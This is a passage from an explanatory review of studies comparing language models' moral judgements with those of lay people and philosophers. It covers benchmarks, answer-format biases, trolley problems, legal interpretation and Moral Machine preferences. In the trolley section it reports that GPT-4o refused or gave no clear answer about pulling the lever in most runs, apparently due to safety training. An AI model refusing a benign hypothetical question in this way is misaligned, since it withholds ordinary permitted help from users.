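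The survey contains more promising questions for comparing philosophers with the public. For example, three-quarters of the philosophers thought capital punishment impermissible, while about half of Americans tell pollsters they support it. Two-thirds of the philosophers were atheists, a far higher share than among the American public. A model's answers to such questions would show which group it was closer to, though other academics may well share the philosophers' views.

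### Imitating individual philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) used the same survey but asked models to answer as specific philosophers would. They gave the models profiles of 277 real philosophers, with details such as their research specialities and where and when they had earned their doctorates. The seven models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B) and a version of Llama with extra training on philosophers' answers.

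Shi and Haupt coded each answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The average variance per question was 0.062 among the philosophers but 0.026 to 0.043 among the models' imitations of them. Claude's imagined philosophers were unanimous on 10 of the 100 questions. Shi and Haupt conclude that models create an artificial consensus.

Some of this narrowing would happen even with perfect imitation. Let Y be a philosopher's answer and X her profile. Then

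Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The left side is the variance among real philosophers. On the right, the first term is the variance that profiles predict, and the second is the disagreement among philosophers with identical profiles. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0, so a model gave essentially one answer per profile. Even if that answer were the exact average for philosophers with that profile, the variance of the model's answers would be too low because it would lack the second term. That term is probably large, since a degree and a speciality are weak predictors of whether someone would want to live for ever.

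The models also stereotyped specialists by overestimating how much their views differ from those of other philosophers, which is harder to excuse. In the full survey, philosophers of biology were not significantly more likely than others to think that personal identity is a biological matter, yet GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B predicted an average difference of 43 percentage points. All seven models also predicted that specialists in ancient philosophy would favour Aristotle's account of practical reason more than other philosophers do, by 69 points on average. The real difference was 26 points in the full survey and about 2 among the 277 philosophers, very few of whom were specialists in the field.

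The models did best on questions where philosophers agree, such as whether other people have minds. They did much worse on capital punishment, politics and immortality. Extra training on philosophers' answers made the relationships between Llama's answers to different questions more like those found among real philosophers, but it also made the answers less varied. On 15 questions, the retrained model gave the same answer for every philosopher.

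This study tests how well models imitate other people, so it can't show whose views a model's answers resemble when it isn't imitating anyone. A model could imitate philosophers badly and still agree with most of them. But the study does bear on the idea that models have learned what experts think and only need prompting or post-training to say it. These models seem to have learned only roughly what philosophers in each speciality think. A model that relied on that knowledge might give answers that sound typical of a philosopher of biology but don't always match the ones philosophers of biology give.

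### Marking the reasoning

Since philosophers disagree so much about verdicts, several teams have judged models' reasoning instead. For the largest such test, *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates, to write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, for instance about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show she cares. In others, an AI has to act by itself, for instance by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

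Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in all. A criterion might require the answer to list everyone the decision affects, or to explain how it weighs one duty against another. The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 for something essential to −3 for something badly wrong, and a second expert reviewed each list. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then marked the answers.

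A response can score well whichever choice it defends. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had one group of experts write essays defending one choice in 30 of the dilemmas and another group defend the alternative. The two sets of essays scored about the same. A model could therefore earn full marks while recommending something most philosophers would reject.

The main results cover the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote out before their final answers. On average, this reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. The averages for identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly and being helpful were all between 50% and 54%. Qwen3-235B scored highest on logical weighing, at 65.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 26.9%.

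Larger models did not reliably do better, and scores were almost unrelated to performance in mathematics or coding. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models spell out more of their steps and so satisfy more criteria. Preliminary reasoning is also an odd thing to mark, because a model may use it to plan an answer. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, wrote that it should provide a balanced analysis but did not yet provide one. Companies also often publish only a summary of this reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last on logic but later scored highest of 13 models when other researchers marked final answers instead.

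In a smaller set of 150 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues told models to reason according to a particular theory. The models did best with Kant's version of deontology (65.9%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%), a form of consequentialism, and less well with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%). Philosophers in the PhilPapers survey endorsed virtue ethics slightly more often than deontology or consequentialism. The models' strengths therefore don't match the profession's preferences, although applying a theory well is different from accepting it. Rules and sums of happiness may be easier to apply in writing than an idea of good character.

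### A dispute over the marking

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores make models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis could include, while the models had written essays, which could not sensibly include everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' lists these covered, taking the weights into account.

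| Model | Coverage by the model's list | Coverage by its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Models can evidently identify most of the considerations that philosophers consider important, even when they leave them out of an answer. But the last row is a reason for caution. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, and few people would call it an expert in ethics. If its list covers 81% of the philosophers' points, either most of those points are fairly obvious or the model doing the marking marks too leniently. If the points are obvious, a thoughtful lay person's list might do just as well.

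Models' lists also included points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared lists for 100 dilemmas and 11 models, and counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Models had more of these extra points even though the dilemmas were picked because the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting concrete steps. The philosophers' extra points were more often about effects on particular people, such as on someone's career.

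This is a small sign of a style more typical of models than of philosophers. The style seems to reflect post-training that makes assistants balanced and useful. But this doesn't show that models and philosophers disagree, since a philosopher may have left a point out because it seemed too obvious to list.

Zhu and Lazar found that models scored much higher after two language models rewrote many of the benchmark's criteria. The benchmark's instructions said that each criterion should describe a single point that most good answers would contain. GPT-5.4 judged that many of the philosophers' criteria were not general enough, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

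Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. When a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made nearly the same point, the same answers satisfied the philosopher's version 89% of the time and the model's 93%. The philosophers sometimes required two things at once, such as a solution that is both suitable and humane.

But models decided which criteria were too demanding, and the models' scores then rose. According to Zhu and Lazar, the stricter criteria sometimes required an answer to mention a consideration and also explain how it affects the overall reasoning. That explanation may be what separates a philosopher's analysis from a list of relevant considerations. The result would be more convincing if philosophers had rewritten the criteria without seeing the effect on models' scores.

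The revised test also barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 and Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0. They were also only about three points apart under the original criteria. Answers probably score well on criteria of this kind by mentioning things, though small models may reason about morals nearly as well as large ones.

Zhu and Lazar write that models match or exceed "expert human performance" at identifying and weighing considerations, but they later acknowledge that they have no human comparison for analysing the dilemmas, so a score of 60% might be above or below a human's. Chiu and colleagues did score experts' essays on 30 of the dilemmas, but they did so to test the criteria, and they had no essays by lay people. Without scores for lay people, neither the original results nor the revised ones can support the expert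 hypothesis over the lay one. The most useful addition would be three sets of human essays on the same dilemmas, by philosophers who didn't write the criteria, by other graduates and by members of the public. If the philosophers scored 90 and the other two groups scored 50, a model's score of 89 would support the expert hypothesis.

### Reasons or verdicts

The case for judging models' reasons arose from a worry about the verdicts in earlier tests. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that 68 of them tested models' verdicts. Three-quarters of the papers compared models' judgements with a reference answer, such as the majority view of people recruited online. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of the reference answer.

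They argue that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions. No single verdict on such a question is correct, so they think a model shouldn't be marked wrong for failing to give a particular one. They would instead check whether its verdicts are consistent and within reasonable bounds, whether it gives good reasons, and whether it can work within a different ethical outlook when a user asks it to. The MINT Research Lab, which Lazar's group runs at Johns Hopkins University, now checks whether a model notices what matters in a case, connects its reasons to those features, uses those reasons to reach a verdict, and gives verdicts that are consistent with one another.

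This is a strong argument against treating a majority view as the moral truth. It is a weaker argument against comparing models with human groups, because a model can resemble experts whether or not the experts are right. Where experts mostly agree, verdicts are still the most direct evidence of whether models resemble them.

Comparing reasons could help where experts disagree. Philosophers who eat meat and those who don't may still raise many of the same considerations, some of which would rarely occur to anyone else. If so, a researcher could identify a philosophical way of thinking even on a question that philosophers haven't settled, and test whether models share it. The lists from *MoReBench* would be a good starting point once somebody had collected lists from lay people too.

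*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral reasoning with that of lay people. It assessed whether models could identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when they needed more information. On stories from published research, models generally did better than lay people. GPT-4o was significantly ahead on four of the five abilities, according to MINT Research Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*.

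Kilov and colleagues then wrote new stories that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided words that would signal which facts mattered. Several of the models did worse than the lay people on these stories. The usual stories, such as those about trolleys, contain little except the morally relevant facts, so a model doesn't have to find them. Snoswell and colleagues knew of only one paper that had given models anything like a raw stream of information.

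These models did better than lay people on one kind of story and worse on the other, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that they judge like lay people. It also counts against the idea that they judge like experts, since an ethicist should presumably be good at finding what matters in a messy case.

### Whether models reason better than most people

Lazar co-wrote most of this work, including both the sceptical papers and the optimistic one. As of 2026, he thinks models probably reason about morals better than the median person does. The first of Kilov's experiments supports this view. So does the raters' preference for GPT-4o's advice over Appiah's, though that may be weak evidence. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults also rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human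 ones when they didn't know the source.

The experiment with hidden facts that Lazar co-authored is an obvious objection. He could reply that it used models from 2025 or earlier, and that newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant details. That may be true, but Zhu and Lazar cite work from 2026 by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

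The comparison may also be unfair to the median person. Someone answering an online survey for a few dollars has little reason to write down every consideration that occurs to her, whereas a model produces a full page with no extra effort. The gap might be much smaller if she had an hour and a reward for a good answer.

Even if Lazar is right, models could be better than most people without being much like philosophers. A conscientious social worker probably reasons about family conflicts better than the median person, and a novelist might too. Philosophers' judgements also shift with the order in which they read cases. A model that met their standards of argument more consistently than they do would therefore disagree with them on some of those cases. That disagreement would be evidence against the expert hypothesis, but it would hardly be a fault in the model.

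## Patterns of judgement that no human group shows

To support the sui generis hypothesis, a pattern in a model's judgements has to be missing from every human group, not just one, and has to persist when researchers ask the question differently. Two familiar candidates are models' exaggerated reactions to details in Almeida and colleagues' experiments and their rigidity when Katz and Zamir told them to apply the law. Other candidates concern how little a model's answers vary and how much they depend on the wording of the question, though some of these turn out to be by-products of the test.

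### One answer where people divide

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) introduced the term "correct-answer effect" in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They ran GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) about 1,000 times on each of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on thousands of people. In six of the 14, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned analysis of those six studies impossible.

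Many Labs 2 asked 6,842 people whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, and 17% said yes. GPT-3.5 answered no in all 1,030 runs. It gave the same answer in 982 further runs in which it was prompted to respond as a randomly generated person, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree.

Other uniform answers depended more on the order of the options. GPT-3.5 called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, but when Park and colleagues reversed the list, it called itself strongly liberal in 99.3%. It gave the chairman the highest praise for helping the environment in 99.2% of runs, and no praise in 96.3% when the order was reversed. In both cases it nearly always picked the last option. Park and colleagues checked nine uniform answers this way, and six stayed the same, including the one about pushing the man.

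Even a uniform answer that survives may show only that a single system repeats itself, as a single person would. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, provide a better test because they also pooled the answers of different models. They took dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts to disguise their origin, and the researchers kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised afterwards as forum posts. That left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each. Ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, then gave as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had. If h is the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and m is the share of a model's runs that did, the gap is

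Δ = |h − m|

The gap averaged 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. It was small where people agreed and grew as they disagreed more, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most divisive dilemmas. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means that the model gives one of the two verdicts in 84% of its runs. Chance doesn't explain most of this gap, because two groups of 32 people from the same evenly divided population would differ by only about 0.10 on average.

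When Russo and colleagues pooled verdicts from all the models, the gap on the most divisive dilemmas was still about 0.30, so one model repeating its own answers can't explain it. The models tend to lean the same way on questions that split the forum's users, as the shared form of the sui generis hypothesis predicts. However, the forum's commenters aren't typical of the public.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The researchers sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and compassion. The ten values that models mentioned most accounted for 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten accounted for 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The sorting relied partly on language models, which may classify another model's tidy prose more easily than a forum comment. When the prompt listed values that people tend to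 raise on the topic, the models' verdicts moved much closer to people's, so the models can produce a wider range of judgements than they do by default.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most of the models it covers chose the same verdict as the majority of human annotators, but that models and people gave different moral grounds for those verdicts. The leading models also agreed with each other more than the annotators agreed with one another.

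### A preference for inaction and for "no"

404 Media illustrates a bias in language models with the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Models tend to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, so they recommend opposite things depending on the wording.

The example illustrates a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The researchers first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the materials were 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such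 as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the conflicts. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

People also prefer inaction, so the models' preference for it is another exaggerated human tendency. Their bias towards "no" is more unusual. In a second experiment, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models changed their advice, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

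They then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version with only pretraining showed neither bias, and the chatbot version showed both. Centaur, which was further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, showed neither. Post-training for use as a chatbot therefore seems to have caused the biases, moving the model's judgements away from people's. In Raimondi and colleagues' experiments on the chairman pattern, however, further training made small models judge intention more as people do.

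### What a yes-or-no answer measures

A model that answers "no" to a moral question rejects a proposition, chooses a word, and selects either the first or the second option in the prompt. If its answer changes when the question is reversed, any of these three could be responsible. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

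In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good. A model might say "yes" 30% of the time when asked if it approves of that option, and "no" 90% of the time when asked if it opposes it. (These figures are invented.) Both answers favour the option. Call the two probabilities p<sub>+</sub> and p<sub>−</sub>. Then

z = p<sub>+</sub> + p<sub>−</sub> − 1 = 0.2

b = p<sub>+</sub> − p<sub>−</sub> = −0.6

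Here z is an estimate of the model's view of the option, on a scale from −1 to 1, and b is the bias from the answer format, which is negative when the bias is towards "no". This model slightly favours the option and has a strong bias towards "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would report 30% approval, and one who asked only the second would report 90%.

Changing the order of "yes" and "no" then separates the part of b due to the word from the part due to position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91 when "yes" came first. A preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70, and a preference for the option printed last contributed −0.21. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model showed no reliable preference for rejecting the proposition itself.

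The models' judgements were much more consistent when they answered in their own words. Two other models, used as judges, both found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 free-text answers. The judges sometimes disagreed about whether a model had made a decision, but never about which way it went. The free-text decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations with numerical ratings that the models had given separately. Much of the bias towards "no" therefore looks like a by-product of the answer format. The bias still matters to users who ask yes-or-no questions, and people given the same format don't seem to share it, but it is weaker evidence of how models weigh right and wrong than it first appeared.

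*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral choices. It concludes that previous findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. This conclusion seems fair for studies that made models choose between two labelled options, but too broad for studies that used rating scales. In Huang's experiments, equivalent rating questions typically gave results with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the bias in yes-or-no questions reached 0.9.

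Wording also matters most when a model is undecided. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changes to a scenario mainly flipped verdicts that already varied when a model judged the same text repeatedly. Huang found the same for changes to the answer format. The instability seems less strange given that people are presumably also easiest to sway when they can't decide.

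### Trolleys, refusals and reasoning

A model can also look unlike people because it declined to answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, and found that o1-mini was much more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study on two models without such reasoning (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and two with it (o3-mini and o3).

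The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. Himmelreich also tried other wordings, including one that described the scene in full. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Model | Pull the lever, original wording | Pull the lever, scene described | Push the man, original wording | Push the man, scene described |
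|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

With the original wording, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer about whether to pull the lever in 69% of runs. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training, which he says makes the model less likely to answer when a user seems to want advice about killing someone. When he described the scene, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o and the other three models almost always approved of pulling it. Most lay people and 63% of philosophers would also divert the trolley, so only the models' near-unanimity is unusual.

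In the footbridge case, GPT-4o, like most people, refused to endorse pushing the man. But o3-mini endorsed it in 71% of runs with the full description, and called it permissible in 53% when asked about permissibility. Only 17% of people in Many Labs 2 called it permissible, and 22% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey would push. Convinced utilitarians would push too, though, so some humans share o3-mini's verdict. GPT-4o-mini's approval of pushing rose from 7% to 92% of runs when the question changed from what the user should do to what was permissible. It had also said yes to pulling the lever when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not express a judgement.

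That comparison used different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared each of five models with reasoning on and off (or, for Gemini, at minimal and low settings). The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Across 100 scenarios, the switch changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts. The ethical theory that a model named as the basis for its verdict changed more often (9% to 19%). The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens in Claude to 2,639 in Qwen, so Claude's verdicts may have changed little only because it barely reasoned.

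### Small changes that should matter

Madur also gave the models ten pairs of scenarios that described the same situation in different words. Every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the pairs. This suggests that recent models handle paraphrases well, but a model that was not sensitive enough to wording would also pass. To detect that fault, a researcher has to change a few words in a way that ought to change the verdict.

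*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Sarah Schröder and colleagues, describes such an experiment. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's judgements had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. 374 Americans rated either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The table shows some of the average ratings for both versions.

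| Original scenario | New scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win | Running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
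| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama 3.1, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur's training on millions of human responses seems to have kept it free of the bias towards "no", but it did little to bring the size of these shifts closer to people's.

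The prisoner example is the strongest evidence from the wording experiments that a model judges in a way people don't. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating to a campaign to free innocent prisoners and a campaign to free guilty ones, although any lay person or lawyer who reads the example carefully will see that they differ. The model answered on a rating scale, so a bias towards a word or a position in a list can't easily explain the result. The example also isn't absurd, unlike some of the new scenarios, where a model might take a phrase such as "elderly mosquito" for a mistake despite the warning in the instructions that surprising words were not mistakes.

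This finding may not apply to current models. Schröder and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and GPT-4o-mini was small and cheap even then. In experiments by Nunes and colleagues, models from 2026 did respond when a changed detail affected whether someone had broken a rule's wording or its purpose. That isn't quite the same test, but repeating all 30 pairs on recent models would take an afternoon.

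### Unstable readings of legal text

American courts often ask how an ordinary reader would understand a word in a statute or contract. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, acknowledged asking ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He reasoned that models are trained on an enormous range of writing and so might reflect how people normally use words. His idea depends on models' judgements resembling those of lay people.

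In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a question changes models' verdicts, using 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged. They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways, such as whether the claimant was covered, whether the claimant was not covered, and whether the model disagreed that the claimant was covered. The model reached the same verdict all nine times in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

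The figure understates how consistent a strong model can be. Most of the 15 models were small open models with little or no post-training, and one was GPT-2, from 2019. GPT-4, the strongest, was consistent on at least seven of the nine questions for 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the questions contained double negatives, which confuse people too. The human participants answered only one version, so we don't know how consistent they would have been across all nine.

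With the plainest question, GPT-4's answers explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. Even after Purushothama and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to suit the human data, GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict only 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, presumably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her.

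According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen, then a fellow at Harvard, put 100 historical questions of interpretation to 16 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in more than 800,000 queries. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that red is the best colour in the world, could change a model's answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. She concludes that the models fail as ordinary readers. But people's judgements also shift with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two stories, so we can't be sure this pattern is peculiar to models without testing people on questions with the same remarks added.

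Chen suggests that models might still help to identify easy cases. If many models agree under many different prompts that a car is a vehicle, people probably agree too. But in the Reddit results, the models leaned the same way even on questions that divided people evenly. Agreement among models may therefore be poor evidence of agreement among people, except perhaps on questions as simple as the one about cars.

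### Failings and concepts that models share with people

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet share a peculiar human inconsistency involving Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Models that judged in a wholly alien way would be unlikely to reproduce people's inconsistencies.

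A man and a woman work at a hospital, where one is a doctor and the other a nurse. One of them, say the woman, has recently performed surgery. How likely is she to be the doctor? Let π be the probability before the news about the surgery, and let d and n be the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. Bayes' rule gives

P(doctor | surgery) = dπ / [dπ + n(1 − π)]

People come close to this answer, and so did both models. The models were more rigid, because they set n to exactly zero in at least 99% of trials, which makes the answer 100% regardless of π.

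Many people who have just reasoned this way themselves call someone else unintelligent, immoral or sexist for judging a surgeon more likely to be a man, although that judgement follows from the same kind of statistics. Both models showed this hypocrisy more strongly than people did, although Vitali and Banaji had thought that models might avoid it.

The original human study appeared in 2019, so it could have been in the models' training data. Post-training also discourages gender stereotypes, which might explain why the models were so harsh. Either way, the result fits a familiar pattern in which models' judgements shift in the same direction as people's but by a different amount. *A moral Turing test* reports the same pattern in GPT-3.5. The model's departures from utilitarian answers depended on how a dilemma was framed, as people's do, and may have been even larger than people's.

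Some researchers have looked inside the models for human-like moral concepts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven open models, each before and after post-training. They used moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they gave the models about 200 short stories and recorded the internal activity at the end of each story, which is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average for other stories from the average for stories about, say, care gives a direction:

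v = (mean activity for care stories) − (mean activity for other stories)

They scaled v to a length of 1 and took its dot product with the activity h that a new text produces. The resulting score, s = v · h, measures how strongly the model represents that text as being about care. The researchers applied this to Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. In all seven pretrained models, posts about each foundation scored reliably higher than the comparison posts, so the models had acquired these distinctions before any post-training. Adding a multiple of v to a model's activity made it give more weight to the corresponding foundation on a questionnaire, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This worked in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, which suggests that the models use these representations when they answer.

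This is good evidence against the idea that models have no human-like moral concepts. But some of the differences were slight. In the weakest cases, a post about a foundation would outscore a comparison post not much more than 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Models could also share people's concepts and still reach different verdicts, just as two people can agree that a case involves loyalty but disagree about how much loyalty matters. The result can't show whether models are closer to lay people or experts, since both groups presumably have these concepts.

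Yu and colleagues also found that post-training changed the representations differently in each model family, sharpening the one for care in Llama 3.1 8B and blurring all five in Qwen2.5 7B. These findings, along with the biases that appeared only in the chatbot version of Llama, suggest that post-training is a likely source of departures from human judgement that are found in only one company's models.

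### What persists in newer models

Bias from the answer format has persisted into 2026, though its form has changed. Huang tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and each showed at least one such bias at every level of reasoning tested. The older bias towards answering "no" was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. Several newer models instead tended to agree with whatever proposition they were given.

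GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning is the clearest case. Its bias in ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08, which could be due to chance, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this in the ordinary questions. Survey researchers have found a similar tendency in people, who often agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. The newer bias may therefore be closer to human behaviour than the older one, but Huang did not measure it in people, so we don't know whether theirs would be as large.

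More reasoning often reduced these biases. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull fell from 0.42 to 0.22, and Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most intensive reasoning left the effect of the answer word in place, though it almost eliminated the preference for the option printed last.

Madur's experiment gives some evidence on whether recent models differ from people in the same way as each other. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, they agreed no more than chance would predict when they answered without reasoning, and slightly more when they reasoned. Agreement was low partly because Madur selected those 21 for containing a disagreement. Even so, philosophers also dispute many of these cases, and if the five models shared one non-human way of judging, we would not expect them to disagree there.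 No people judged the scenarios, so the 79 shared verdicts could be ones that nearly everybody would give.

The evidence on the remaining patterns is older. Both the models that favoured inaction more than people did and those that barely distinguished between freeing innocent and guilty prisoners date from 2024. The Reddit comparison included o3-mini, from early 2025, but no model from 2026. Of these patterns, the narrow range of verdicts seems the least likely to have disappeared by itself, because a company that trains an assistant to give good answers has little reason to make it vary its verdicts as much as the public does.

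## Whether a model has one stable profile at all

The lay, expert and sui generis hypotheses all assume that language models in general, or at least individual models, have a profile, a pattern of judgements that can be compared with people's. This assumption would fail if models judged too differently from one another, or if a single model's judgements changed whenever its role did.

### Fifty-two models and one accident

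In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In 2024, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave scenarios of this kind to 52 models, usually 10,000 or 50,000 per model. For each of nine features, such as age or obeying the traffic signals, they estimated how much it affected who survived:

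a = P(spared | feature) − P(spared | opposite feature)

The estimate averages over everything else in the scenarios. A value of 0.5 for pedestrians means they were 50 percentage points more likely to be spared than passengers. The table shows this preference in people and some of the models.

| Who chose | Preference for pedestrians over passengers |
|---|---|
| People | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 0.1 |
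| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (version 001) | −0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (version 002) | 0.7 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly protecting passengers to strongly protecting pedestrians in a single update. The Claude models formed two groups that did not correspond to their names or sizes. One included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, and the other included Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured law-abiding people (0.7), but later versions showed no preference either way.

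The models were more alike on other features. Most of the larger models spared humans over pets and bigger groups over smaller ones, as people do but often more strongly. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on both, against about 0.6 for people. People slightly favour the physically fit (0.2), but GPT-4 slightly favoured the unfit (−0.1), and the Gemini models (−0.3) and one of the Claude groups (−0.5) favoured them more clearly.

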